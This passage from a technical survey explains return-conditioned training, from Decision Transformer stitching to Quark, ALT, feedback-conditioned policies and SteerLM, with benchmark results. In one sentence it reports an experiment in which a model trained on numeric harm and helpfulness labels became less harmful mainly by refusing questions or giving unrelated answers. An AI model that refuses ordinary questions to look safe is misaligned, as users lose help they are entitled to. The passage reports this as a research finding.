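The Decision Transformer's memory can make matters worse. Even if someone raised the request to 1 at the junction, the model's input would still include the episode's start at A, and no recorded episode from A turned right. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this in a walled version of their simulation. When all the recorded episodes from the start moved towards the place where the successful routes began, RvS did almost as well as the value-based methods and the Decision Transformer failed completely. They then added recordings that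 left the start in a different direction, and RvS failed as well. They concluded that RvS's stitching in the first test came from following the most common action, not from the return it was given.

Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, tested stitching on Hopper by removing the best episodes from the training data. CQL generally outperformed the best remaining episode, but the Decision Transformer never did.

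### Value-based methods and cloning

Value-based methods don't need a nearly deterministic environment, a well-chosen requested return or return coverage. They average over lucky and unlucky outcomes, and the data only have to cover the states and actions that a good policy would use. But their guarantees require a network that can represent the value estimates at every stage of training, which is hard to check, and in practice training is often unstable. Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw this with a simulated hand that manipulates a pen. The Decision Transformer beat the value-based methods with 25 human demonstrations, but the value-based methods recovered with 5,000 expert episodes. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that neither approach creates evidence about outcomes that is missing from the data.

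Cloning the best episodes has almost the same guarantee as return conditioning, except that it depends on the share of episodes above the cutoff instead of return coverage. Both methods can also imitate actions that succeeded only by luck. In the first gamble, the top 5 per cent of the recordings are exactly the winning bets. The main difference is that cloning discards the episodes below the cutoff, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues expected conditioning to do better when poor episodes still contain useful information about the task.

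Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the Decision Transformer with cloning only the best episodes. They used tasks with late rewards, where the Decision Transformer had looked strongest. On the nine standard robot data sets, with the whole return moved to the last step, cloning the top tenth of episodes scored 78.2 on average and the Decision Transformer 75.4. Cloning was ahead on seven of the nine. On two robot-arm tasks, cloning only the successful episodes succeeded 89 per cent of the time, against 86 per cent for the Decision Transformer. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, but the cloning network had half as many parameters and trained in about a third of the time.

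Omori and colleagues argue that when the only reward is for success at the end, the return label only shows which episodes succeeded, which is the same information a filter uses. They also trained the Decision Transformer on only the filtered data. Its average on the walking robots fell to 72.9, so it had probably learned something from the poor episodes, though not enough to outperform cloning. On the robot arm, filtering raised its success rate to 91 per cent.

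### Repairs and their costs

Yamagata and colleagues keep the Decision Transformer and change its labels. They first train CQL on the recordings to estimate V(s), the value of each state. They then work backwards through each episode and compute a new return-to-go:

new R̂ₜ = rₜ + max(new R̂ₜ₊₁, V(sₜ₊₁))

If a state's estimated value is higher than the return the episode went on to earn from it, the estimate replaces the recorded return-to-go. In the earlier route-finding example, the walk from A went through B and then C to the goal, so its recorded return-to-go at A was −3. The value of B is −1, because another walk went straight from there to the goal. Adding the reward of −1 for the step from A to B gives a new label of −2 at A. A request of −2 now takes the agent from A to B, where the request becomes −1 and the agent takes the direct route.

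The new labels helped most in mazes that require stitching. In the largest one, they raised the score from 2.3 to 31.0, compared with 49.6 for CQL alone. Yamagata and colleagues closed the gap by discounting later rewards in the labels, but they needed a different discount for the largest maze than for the two smaller ones. Bad value estimates can also make good labels worse. On Walker's practice recordings with delayed rewards, CQL overestimated the value of most states, and relabelling cut the Decision Transformer's score from 51.6 to 29.6.

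Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, change the request instead. At every step, their method, R²CSL, requests the best return that any recorded episode achieved from the current state, rather than lowering the previous request by exactly the reward received. At B in the route-finding example, it would request −1 however the agent got there. Chen and colleagues had achieved something similar in that task by having the model predict its own return-to-go.

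Liu and colleagues prove, without using a value-based method, that this policy is at least as good as any that follows the usual rule when outcomes are certain. A single request of this kind can still miss routes that combine three or more episodes. To find those, they relabel the recordings repeatedly, each time replacing a return-to-go with the immediate reward plus the best label at the next state, if that sum is higher. After H − 1 passes, the method finds the best policy that the recorded actions allow. Value-based methods pass values backwards in a similar way, so the improvement comes partly from bringing back this step, which return conditioning had left out.

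In realistic tasks, few states occur twice, so a second network has to estimate the best return from each state by predicting a high quantile of the recorded returns. The right quantile depends on how rare the good episodes are. In a maze where 10 per cent of the recordings reached the goal, the 95th percentile worked and the 85th failed. When 1 per cent reached it, the researchers needed the 99th percentile. On the nine robot data sets, using these estimates raised the Decision Transformer's average only slightly, from 74.7 to about 76.5. The simpler RvS network gained more, scoring 66.9 compared with 58.2 for the best of three fixed requests.

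Neither repair corrects for luck. In the first gamble, the best recorded return is 1, so R²CSL would condition on a return of 1 and take the risky action. Liu and colleagues call stochastic environments an open problem for their approach.

Paster and colleagues address luck directly with a method called ESPER. They prove that a model can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome says nothing extra about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. A return of 1 in the gamble fails this test, because it reveals that the bet paid off. ESPER replaces it in three steps:

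1. A network sorts the episodes into clusters. A second network tries to use the clusters to predict what the environment did next, and the first learns to make the clusters useless for this while keeping them informative about the agent's actions.
2. Another network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. The policy trains on these averages in place of the recorded returns.

In the gamble, the risky episodes form one cluster, averaging 0.1, and the safe ones form another, averaging 0.9, so asking for the highest label now produces the safe action. In 2048, ESPER won 81 per cent of its games, compared with 70 for CQL and 57 for the Decision Transformer. It also gave users better control, letting them set its win rate anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent. In Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes left one column open, ESPER averaged 0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1, and CQL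 averaged 0.61. The paper gives two figures for the Decision Transformer's best result there, 0.8 and 0.2, both well below ESPER's.

ESPER's drawback is the extra training. It needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and training two networks against each other is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. The clusters can also differ from run to run, which affects the final policy.

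### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

In *Trust Guided Decision Transformer*, Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) compare a wide range of methods on D4RL. The table gives averages of their individual scores.

| Tasks | Cloning everything | Decision Transformer | CQL | IQL | Value-guided DT | Trust-guided DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots (9 data sets) | 52.6 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 76.5 | 84.1 | 86.3 |
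| Robot hand (6) | 17.5 | 32.2 | 15.6 | 19.7 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| Kitchen chores (2) | 49.4 | 54.4 | 46.8 | 54.4 | 71.0 | 73.2 |
| Mazes with a moving point (2) | 62.0 | 19.6 | 64.3 | 38.5 | 74.2 | 79.1 |
| Mazes with a four-legged robot (3) | 33.4 | 44.3 | 70.6 | 73.8 | 76.7 | 84.7 |

The plain Decision Transformer matches the value-based methods on the walking robots and beats them on the robot hand. It is far behind them in the mazes, where stitching matters most, and in the point mazes even plain cloning does much better. Decision Transformers that also use learned values have the highest average in every row.

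The trust-guided version, Gautam and colleagues' own, addresses a further problem. The model trains on recorded histories, but in use its input is a history it has produced itself, which can drift away from anything in the data. At each step, their method considers several lengths of history, rejects those that have recently led to unusually large errors in predicting the next state, and uses a value estimate to choose among the actions the remaining ones suggest.

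Gautam and colleagues took most of the other scores from published papers, so differences of a few points mean little. The gap in the mazes is much larger, and Liu and colleagues found it too. In their comparison, the Decision Transformer scored zero in both medium-sized mazes for the four-legged robot, and R²CSL scored only between 1 and 4. QT, a transformer that is also trained to favour actions with high estimated values, scored 59.3 in one of them. It also averaged 89.8 on the walking robots.

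But learned values may not account for all of the recent progress. Wang and colleagues report that a Decision Transformer simplified only by removing the redundant returns from its input is competitive with recent versions that add value-based techniques.

### What changes for language models

A language model writing a single answer comes close to meeting the determinism condition. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and adding a given token to it always produces the same new state. The prompts can vary at random because the theorem allows random starting states, so the only remaining source of chance is the rating.

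Suppose a model answering the wine-stain question recommends salt nine times as often as it gives the full instructions. Raters give a score of 9 to the full instructions 90% of the time and, perhaps because they are in a hurry, to the salt answer 10% of the time. These proportions match the second gamble, so a model trained on these ratings gives the salt answer half the time when the user requests a 9.

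The problem gets worse as the requested score gets rarer. If 1 per cent of answers deserve the top score and raters mistakenly give it to 1 per cent of the others, about half of the top-scored answers don't deserve it. Collecting more answers with one rating each doesn't change that share. Averaging several ratings of each answer reduces it, for much the same reason that ESPER's averages help in the gamble. SteerLM replaces the raters' scores with a model's predictions, which also removes some of the noise.

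A typical reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, which removes this kind of luck, but its mistakes are also consistent. If it overrates long answers, a request for a high score will tend to produce long answers, no matter how many examples the developer collects.

Stitching also works differently for text. Once two recorded answers differ by a word, they never reach the same state again, because the state includes everything written so far. A method therefore has no later shared state at which to switch from one answer to the other. Combining a good opening with a good ending depends on how well the network generalises, with or without a value-based method.

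Outcomes become random again when other people or programs take part. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks with random outcomes, because an agent cannot control the replies it gets. The results of tools can be just as unpredictable. For example, a support chatbot might either guess the customer's problem or ask a question first. Asking nearly always earns a good rating, slightly reduced for the extra message. Guessing usually annoys the customer but occasionally solves the problem at once and earns the top rating, so the chatbot will guess if the developer requests that rating.

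## How are rewards given to a language model as tokens or as words?

The Decision Transformer takes the requested return as a number, but a language model's input is text. Quark replaces the number with a reward token that stands for a range of scores. Later methods use ordinary words, from "Good" or "Bad" to a full sentence of criticism. A pretrained model has already partly learned what these words mean.

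### Quark's loop

Lu and colleagues designed Quark to remove bad habits, such as toxic language, from a model that has finished pretraining. The developer supplies a set of prompts and a program that scores answers. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The model answers every prompt, and the scored answers go into a pool. In the first round, the original model writes them without a reward token. In later rounds, the current model writes them with the top reward token in front of the prompt.
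2. The program sorts the whole pool by score, cuts it into K bands of equal size and gives each band its own token, from r₁ for the worst to r_K for the best.
3. The model trains on answers from every band, with the band's token in front of the prompt.

Suppose K is 3 and the first pool holds six answers, which score 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. The top band contains the 6 and the 9. In the next round, the model writes six more answers with the top token, and they score 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 and 9. The top band of the enlarged pool now contains the 8 and the three 9s, and the original 6 has dropped to the middle band. As long as some of the new answers are better than the old ones, the top token labels better text in each round.

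For an answer y to a prompt x in band k, the loss is

L = − log p(y | x, r_k) + β · Σₜ KL( p₀(· | hₜ) ‖ p(· | hₜ, r_k) )

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is the original model, and hₜ is the prompt plus the answer's tokens before position t. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss, and the second is a KL penalty, with β set to 0.05 by default. At each position, the penalty compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. The version of PPO that Lu and colleagues compared with Quark uses only the tokens the model wrote, which gives a noisier estimate. Quark gives the original model no reward token, so the penalty pulls the model in training towards the same behaviour for every reward band.

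The Decision Transformer trains on a fixed set of recordings, whereas Quark keeps adding fresh samples. Quark also scores each answer as a whole, so it has no return-to-go to update. Return coverage improves too, because fresh samples make high scores more common and equal bands ensure that the top token always labels 1/K of the pool. That share can vary between prompts, though. If every answer to an easy prompt scores well, they can all land in the top band, and the token then partly describes the prompt.

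### Toxicity, tone and repetition

Lu and colleagues published their tests in 2022, using models that are tiny by current standards. For toxicity, they trained GPT-2 large with five reward bands on 85,000 prompts from a collection that tends to provoke offensive text. The rewards came from the Perspective API, a Google service that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is. They had each model continue each of 10,000 harmless-looking prompts 25 times and recorded the score of the most toxic continuation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

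| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 |

Quark removed slightly more toxicity than PPO and stayed closer to the original model's fluency, without using PPO's second network. The same pattern held on story-writing prompts from a different collection, where the average maximum toxicity was 0.193 for Quark and 0.234 for PPO.

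Human raters compared the texts in pairs and could call a tie. On the main prompts, they found Quark less toxic than the original model in 21 per cent of pairs and more toxic in 7 per cent. They found no difference in toxicity between Quark and PPO, with each rated less toxic in 12 per cent of pairs, although the paper summarises the ratings as showing that Quark was less toxic than every alternative. They rated Quark's text more relevant than PPO's (22 per cent to 14) and more fluent (28 to 18), and on the story prompts they also rated it less toxic (15 to 8). The automatic scores, where Quark had a small lead, came from the same service that had supplied the rewards, so the better guide is the human ratings, which favour Quark mainly for the quality of its text.

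In the positive-tone test where CTRL succeeded 62 per cent of the time, Quark reached 95 per cent and PPO 94 per cent, with similar perplexities. Quark was less effective at stopping a smaller GPT-2 from repeating itself. It raised the model's score on a diversity measure from 0.04 to 0.35, while unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of repeated words, raised it to 0.61. Combining the two methods raised it to 0.67, and human raters clearly preferred the combination to either method alone. If a developer can penalize a fault directly in the loss, that may work better than scoring whole answers, but using the scores as well can still help.

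### What the tokens and fresh samples contribute

Lu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and measured toxicity on a separate set of prompts.

| How the model wrote new answers | Bands used in training | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the top token | All | 0.194 | 12.72 |
| With a random token | All | 0.286 | 12.40 |
| Original model, no token | All | 0.291 | 12.53 |
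| With the top token | Top only | 0.115 | 21.92 |
| Current model, no token | Top only | 0.263 | 14.19 |

Exploration made a large difference. When the new answers came from the original model or were conditioned on randomly chosen reward tokens, the pool contained fewer very clean texts and the final model was much more toxic. Lu and colleagues also found that sampling more often during training lowered toxicity and increased variety.

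Training only on the top band gave the lowest toxicity, but perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92, and the number of distinct word pairs, relative to the length of the text, fell from 0.79 to 0.43. The researchers suspect that the model overfitted to a small set of clean texts. In the robot experiments, training on the worse episodes often added little beyond what a filter could achieve, but here the worse answers seem to have kept the model's language varied. The last row is puzzling because it also trains on the top band alone, where the token never changes and so carries no information, yet leaving the token out more than doubled the toxicity.

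Using more bands lowered toxicity further, because the top band then held a smaller, less toxic share of the pool, but it made the text slightly less fluent. The choice of KL penalty barely changed toxicity but did affect fluency. Perplexity was 12.72 with the exact penalty, 13.29 with no penalty and 13.86 with the noisier estimate.

As training went on, the model's text also became less toxic under every token, including the one for the worst band. The bands stayed in the correct order throughout, so the tokens still gave control over relative toxicity.

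### Better and worse answers in one sequence

A new reward token has no learned meaning at first. *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) instead gives rewards in words the model has already learned. It also puts two answers into the same training sequence so that the model can learn from the contrast.

The training data are recorded comparisons in which a person preferred one answer to another. For the wine-stain question, a sequence could contain the question, the word "Bad" and the advice about salt, followed by the word "Good" and the full instructions. When the model learns to write the full instructions, its input includes the weaker answer and its label. Other templates use phrases such as "a good summary" and "a worse summary", and some put the better answer first. The wording of the labels comes from these templates, not from comments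 that people wrote. After training, the user adds "Good" to the prompt without supplying a bad answer.

Training computes no loss on the words of the verdict, because learning to write them interferes with writing answers. The method also hides up to 5 per cent of the earlier tokens at random, because the two answers in a pair are often nearly the same and the model could otherwise predict most of the second by copying the first. Another term in the loss keeps the model good at predicting its original pretraining text.

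The researchers tested Chain of Hindsight on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and hired 75 people to compare its output with that of other methods. For summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred Chain of Hindsight to PPO in 45 per cent of comparisons and PPO in 31 per cent, with the rest tied. For dialogue, they preferred Chain of Hindsight in 37 per cent and PPO in 23 per cent. The dialogue test used recorded conversations in which the researchers replaced the assistant's replies with the models' own.

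Raters preferred Chain of Hindsight to a version with only one labelled answer per sequence, much like the Decision Transformer, by 42 per cent to 30 on summaries and by 37 to 22 on dialogue. The choice of words mattered less. When the fuller phrases were compared with only "Good" and "Bad", 74 per cent of comparisons were ties, and the fuller phrases won by 15 per cent to 11. Most of the benefit seems to come from the paired answers. It also depended on model size, since the smallest models did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with plain SFT.

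### The same bands with names

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) allows a more direct comparison of tokens and words. Its method, ALT, keeps Quark's loop and five toxicity bands but labels the bands "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic". The model trains with the label in front of the prompt, and the user requests "nontoxic". The loss has Quark's two terms plus one that rewards varied output.

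With GPT-2 large, ALT reduced average maximum toxicity to 0.082, at a perplexity of 12.31. The researchers describe this as 62 per cent less toxicity than PPO's 0.218, but the PPO figure comes from an older version of Google's Perspective API. When they rescored Quark's published model with the newer version, its toxicity fell from 0.196 to 0.148. Measured the same way, ALT's text was still about 45 per cent less toxic than Quark's, a large gain for replacing five arbitrary tokens with five phrases.

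Abadal Lloret and colleagues then trained GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts, with labels running from "Horrible" to "Excellent". Quark forms its bands by sorting the whole pool of samples, but here the model wrote 96 summaries of each post, and they sorted each post's summaries separately. They call this change crucial for training. The likely reason is that when the whole pool is sorted together, a summary can rank high because its post is easy to summarise rather than because the summary is good.

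| Method | Reward model's score | Share of comparisons with PPO won | Average length in tokens | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.38 | – | 68 | 116,000 |
| Quark | 3.52 | 36% | 49 | 19,000 |
| ALT | 3.58 | 50% | 46 | 19,000 |

GPT-4 judged the comparisons with PPO. It usually preferred PPO's summaries to Quark's, even though Quark's scored higher on the reward model used to train both. PPO's summaries were longer, which may have helped, since GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. That tendency can't explain why ALT did better than Quark, because ALT's summaries were the shortest of the three. ALT and Quark needed only about a sixth as many prompts as PPO, but each round of their training involved generating and scoring nearly 200,000 summaries.

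In a third experiment, GPT-3.5 labelled dialogue answers with one of four phrases, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, ALT increased the number of answers in the best category by 49 per cent and halved the number in the worst. The researchers also trained a model on the same labels written as numbers, such as "harmful:0,helpful:2", and called it SteerLM, after the method that conditions on several attribute scores. This model became less harmful mainly by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing questions or giving unrelated answers. It also moved far from the starting model, and its perplexity became very large, while ALT's stayed close to that of a model trained with DPO.

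This is weak evidence against SteerLM, because the training differed. SteerLM trains a separate model on human ratings to predict the scores, then runs one large round of SFT on existing answers and, optionally, another on the model's own answers. Abadal Lloret and colleagues used GPT-3.5's labels and trained for 20 rounds on small batches of the model's own answers. Their result does suggest that words are safer than digits in such a loop, where each round can amplify the errors of the previous one.

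The words also have to be consistent. When GPT-3.5 wrote a short comment on each summary instead of choosing from a list, training barely improved the model, which won 51 per cent of comparisons with its starting point and 33 per cent with PPO. The researchers think the method failed because GPT-3.5 sometimes made contradictory comments about the same summary.

### Feedback-conditional policies

A year later, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) got much better results with free-form comments. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, they trained what they call a feedback-conditional policy. They argue that a single number discards too much information. A reviewer could give 0.8 both to a correct but repetitive answer and to a compact one full of typos, although the two need different corrections.

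The model learns to write an answer y given the prompt x and the comment c that the answer received. With perfect training, its probabilities are

π(y | x, c) = p₀(y | x) · P(c | x, y) / P(c | x)

The reweighting formula for a requested return also works when the request is a comment instead of a number. Suppose the original model gives the three wine-stain answers equal probability. A reviewer would write "clear and complete" about the full instructions 80 per cent of the time, about the salt answer 10 per cent of the time and about the new-shirt answer never. When asked for a "clear and complete" answer, the model then gives the full instructions 89 per cent of the time. A request for "short but useful" could favour the salt answer, and no single quality score would express that request.

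Luo and colleagues also show that conditioning on praise has the same ideal solution as training with a KL penalty, where the reward is the log probability that an answer earns that praise. In practice, comments rarely repeat word for word, so the method relies on the model to recognise when different wordings express the same judgement.

Training has two stages. In the first, the base model writes eight answers to each problem, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-nano comments on one correct and one incorrect answer, and the base model trains on both. In the second, the model is asked for answers that will receive praise. GPT-5-nano comments on these new answers, and the model trains on each answer together with its comment. If an answer is criticized, the model trains on it as an example of an answer that receives that criticism.

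The table shows average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on five mathematics tests and three tests of general reasoning. Filtering means SFT on correct answers only.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Filtering | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Comments, first stage | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Filtering, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
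| Comments, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The first stage did slightly worse than filtering, and nearly all of the gain in mathematics came from the second stage. As in Quark, fresh samples mattered a lot. The final results are about level with the best GRPO results. In mathematics, the comment-trained model led on three of the five tests and trailed on two. Its average depended on the training schedule and was 35.3 with one update per round instead of four.

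The comparison also favors the new method more than it appears to. GRPO usually trains on mathematics by checking answers against the solution, but here the researchers gave it scores from GPT-5-nano so that both methods learned from the same judge. Despite the paper's title, training on comments also used scores and correctness checks. The researchers chose one right and one wrong answer for each problem, and they used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

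The model learned to follow its labels. On one mathematics test, it got 68.5 per cent right when the requested comment was full of praise and 17.1 per cent when the comment described the answer as incoherent and incomplete. The untrained model got 63.8 per cent, so learning to write bad answers on request hadn't made its good answers worse. A comment that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 23 to 74 per cent. An ordinary instruction-following version of Qwen, given the same comments as instructions, was more accurate but didn't follow them, scoring between 76 and 78 per cent with every comment.

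Requests about length made training unstable in the second stage. When the praise included words such as "concise", the model wrote shorter answers, was praised for being concise, and then wrote still shorter ones. Luo and colleagues removed those comments from the requests. Casual comments were less of a problem. Feedback in the style of an ordinary user gave an average mathematics score of 32.8, compared with 35.3 for feedback in the style of a professional reviewer under the same schedule.

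### Feedback in training only

Most methods published in 2026 use comments differently, because a user usually wants a good first answer without having to describe the praise it should earn. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model answer, read a criticism from a larger model and try again. They then train it to produce the improved answer from the original prompt alone. In a second method, the model learns to predict the criticism as a side task during reinforcement learning.

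An 8-billion-parameter model solved 37 per cent of logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth when trained with GRPO, 80 per cent with the first method and 88 per cent with the second. The gains were much smaller on a standard mathematics test, where the scores were 53, 55 and 57 per cent. The first method did worse when Song and colleagues replaced the criticism with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the criticism mattered. Predicting criticism probably works only as a supplement, because Luo and colleagues found that training a model only to predict criticism cut its average accuracy in mathematics from 27.0 to 9.1.

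*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a similar approach, SDPO, in which the model with feedback in its input acts as a teacher for the same model without the feedback. SDPO learned faster than GRPO on reasoning tasks, and its advantage grew with model size. It can do worse than GRPO on weaker models, which are less able to use their input.

Other researchers' tests have been less favourable to both approaches. In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over eight tests. GRPO scored 39.6, Song and colleagues' criticism-prediction method 39.1, SDPO 38.8 and their own method 46.3. This last method uses comments only when every attempt at a problem fails. GRPO learns nothing from such a problem, because all the attempts have the same score and so none is better than the group's average. A comment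 on what went wrong can lead to a correct attempt, which gives the training a difference in scores to learn from. A program still checks every answer, and its scores determine which answers to reinforce.

### Choosing between bands, scores and words

Bands keep only the order of the answers. Wine-stain answers that score 0, 5 and 9 would fall into the same three bands as answers that score 7, 8 and 9. Keeping only the order suits reward model scores, which have no fixed zero, and ensures that the top label has plenty of examples. But the top band of a poor pool still contains poor answers, and the meaning of each band changes whenever the pool does. Users also can't request anything between two bands or above the top one.

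An absolute score preserves the size of the gaps between responses and means the same thing in every round. It also lets a user combine requests, such as high helpfulness with low verbosity. But the scale has to be consistent. Luo and colleagues point out that praise is easier to earn on a simple mathematics problem than on a hard coding task, so the same number can stand for very different levels of skill. Unlike bands, absolute scores don't guarantee return coverage.

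Written comments can keep the reasons for a judgement, and they may make the score redundant. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a stand-in grader learned as much from an expert grader's comments alone as from the comments together with the expert's deliberation and scores. However, a program can't put comments in order without some further judgement, so the developer needs another way to decide which ones to request. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) also warn in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* that a model trained to respond to criticism may follow even mistaken criticism.

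Special tokens are easier to remove from a model's vocabulary than digits or words. Lu and colleagues note that a developer can delete the tokens for the worst bands before releasing a model, which makes it harder for users to request toxic text. Deleting the word "toxic" from the vocabulary would cause other problems.

Fixed phrases, as in ALT's toxicity test, use words that the model already understands, and each phrase is guaranteed to have examples because it labels a band. But this also makes the phrases relative to the pool. In that test, "nontoxic" means the least toxic fifth of the pool, even if every text in the pool is offensive.

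## How does SteerLM train a model to follow several attribute scores?

Quark's reward token puts each answer on a single scale. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives every answer seven scores, written in ordinary digits, so that a user can ask for a helpful answer with or without jokes. The researchers, at NVIDIA, wanted an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback that used only supervised fine-tuning and left some choices to the user.

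### The four steps

**Step 1: train an attribute predictor.** The scores come from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations with human ratings of each answer. The ratings cover 13 attributes on a scale from 0 to 1. Dong and colleagues kept seven of them, converted them to whole numbers from 0 to 9 and wrote them as a line of text:

`quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0`

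They left out attributes such as hate speech and personal information, because they saw no use in letting anyone turn those up. A language model then learns to write this line after reading a prompt x and an answer y. If v is the line of scores, the loss is

L₁ = − Σₜ log P(vₜ | x, y, v₁ … vₜ₋₁)

SteerLM trains its attribute prediction model with the usual next-token loss, computed only on the scores. The trained model serves as a reward model, but it predicts seven scores instead of one.

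In step 2, the predictor assigns its most probable scores to every training answer, including those that people had already rated. This allows training on data without attribute ratings, such as 348,600 conversations from the AI company Anthropic, compared with 48,800 in Open Assistant. It should also reduce inconsistencies between raters, some of whom misread the instructions or give full marks more readily than others, because the predictor is trained on all of their ratings.

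**Step 3: train on answers, given the scores.** A fresh copy of the base model learns to write the answer from the prompt and the scores:

L₂ = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | v, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The training text is the same as in step 1, except that the line of scores comes before the answer instead of after it. The loss now covers the answer. Poor answers stay in the data with their low scores.

**Step 4: sample, rescore and train again.** The researchers list every combination of scores that occurs in the training data and keep those with a quality of 9. Using only combinations from the data avoids requests for which the model has no examples. The researchers pair training prompts with combinations drawn at random from this list, and the model writes several answers to each. The predictor scores these answers, and the model trains on them with the same loss as in step 3, using the predictor's scores as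 labels instead of the requested ones. If the request was for a quality of 9 and the predictor gives the answer a 7, the answer becomes an example of a 7. This is much like one round of Quark's loop, with absolute scores in place of bands.

### Eighty questions and a long-winded winner

Dong and colleagues trained a 43-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark, which range from general knowledge to role-play and coding. They requested scores of 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for everything else. GPT-4 marked each answer and one from ChatGPT 3.5 side by side from 1 to 10, doing so twice and swapping their order. SteerLM's total was 104.2 per cent of ChatGPT's. A 13-billion-parameter version, built on Llama 2, reached 102.6 per cent, and Guanaco, an open model with 65 billion parameters, reached 102.4 per cent.

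Twelve volunteers then ranked the answers of the three leading models without knowing which was which. The researchers converted the rankings to Elo ratings, as used in chess. SteerLM's rating was 1040, ChatGPT's 981 and Guanaco's 977, which gives SteerLM an expected win rate of 59 per cent against ChatGPT. The 95 per cent intervals overlap widely, at 951 to 1126 for SteerLM and 897 to 1070 for ChatGPT.

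SteerLM's answers were also much longer than ChatGPT's, averaging 1,906 characters to 1,193, and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Of the eight models tested, the three with the longest answers took the top three places in order of length, and the one with the shortest came last. Dong and colleagues think the bias was slight, because SteerLM led its closest rival by 74 Elo points with GPT-4 as judge and by 59 with human judges. But the closest rival was Guanaco when GPT-4 judged and ChatGPT when humans did. When human judges replaced GPT-4, SteerLM's lead over ChatGPT fell from 116 points to 59, while its lead over Guanaco, whose answers averaged 1,648 characters, fell only from 74 to 63. Length therefore probably explains a good part of GPT-4's preference for SteerLM over ChatGPT, and the human judges may have favoured longer answers somewhat too.

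### Where the gain comes from

The most informative part of the paper is its ablation, in which the researchers added the method's components one at a time and had GPT-4 grade each version.

| Version | Percentage of ChatGPT 3.5's score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All of Open Assistant, no scores | 79.7 | – |
| Human scores added | 96.2 | +16.5 |
| Only the 3,400 answers with top quality | 98.1 | +1.9 |
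| Predicted scores in place of human ones | 102.7 | +4.6 |
| Anthropic's conversations and a small set about the model's identity added | 103.7 | +1.0 |
| Step 4 added | 104.2 | +0.5 |

Adding the human scores accounts for two thirds of the total improvement. This is also the cleanest comparison in the table, since the versions with and without scores train on the same answers. However, the baseline imitates good and bad answers alike, so any method that distinguishes them should improve on it.

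The table doesn't include an unlabelled model trained only on the best answers, which would be the other obvious way to separate them. The third row comes close. All 3,400 answers in that subset have the same quality score, so the score gives the model no information, but this version did slightly better than the one trained on the whole collection with its human labels. Guanaco is also close, because its developers used ordinary SFT on the top-rated answers in Open Assistant. Its 102.4 is nearly equal to the 102.7 that SteerLM reached on Open Assistant with predicted scores.

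Dong and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from Guanaco. SteerLM beat Guanaco with a smaller base model and less pretraining, which they attribute to learning from low-quality answers as well as good ones. They also trained versions with 8 and 22 billion parameters and found that SteerLM did better than Guanaco at every comparable size. But the two families have different base models, and the full SteerLM recipe uses far more conversations. The ablation shows that the scores undo the harm of training on data of mixed quality, but not that keeping the poor answers is better than filtering them out.

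Switching to predicted scores gave the second-largest gain, and the gain may be larger than it looks because the paper doesn't make clear whether this version kept the 3,400-answer subset or went back to the full collection, as the final recipe does. If it used the full collection, the right comparison is with 96.2, and the gain is 6.5 points. Either way, cleaner labels helped more than the extra conversations and step 4 combined, which fits the earlier argument that noisy ratings corrupt a request for the top score.

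The last two gains are too small to mean much. Regrading the same answers changed the result by only 0.2 points, but that doesn't account for random variation between training runs or the choice of 80 prompts. The team soon dropped step 4 because it improved the results so little, and NVIDIA's developer tutorial, *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, omits it for simplicity.

### HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

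Open Assistant's attributes weren't ideal for the purpose. Humour had a slightly negative correlation with quality, and creativity only a weak positive one, so neither explained much about why an answer was good. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, therefore collected new ratings. About 200 contractors scored 37,120 answers, up to four for each prompt and all from one 43-billion-parameter model, on five attributes from 0 to 4:

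- **Helpfulness:** how useful the answer is overall.
- **Correctness:** whether it has its facts right and covers what the prompt asked for.
- **Coherence:** whether it is clear and consistent.
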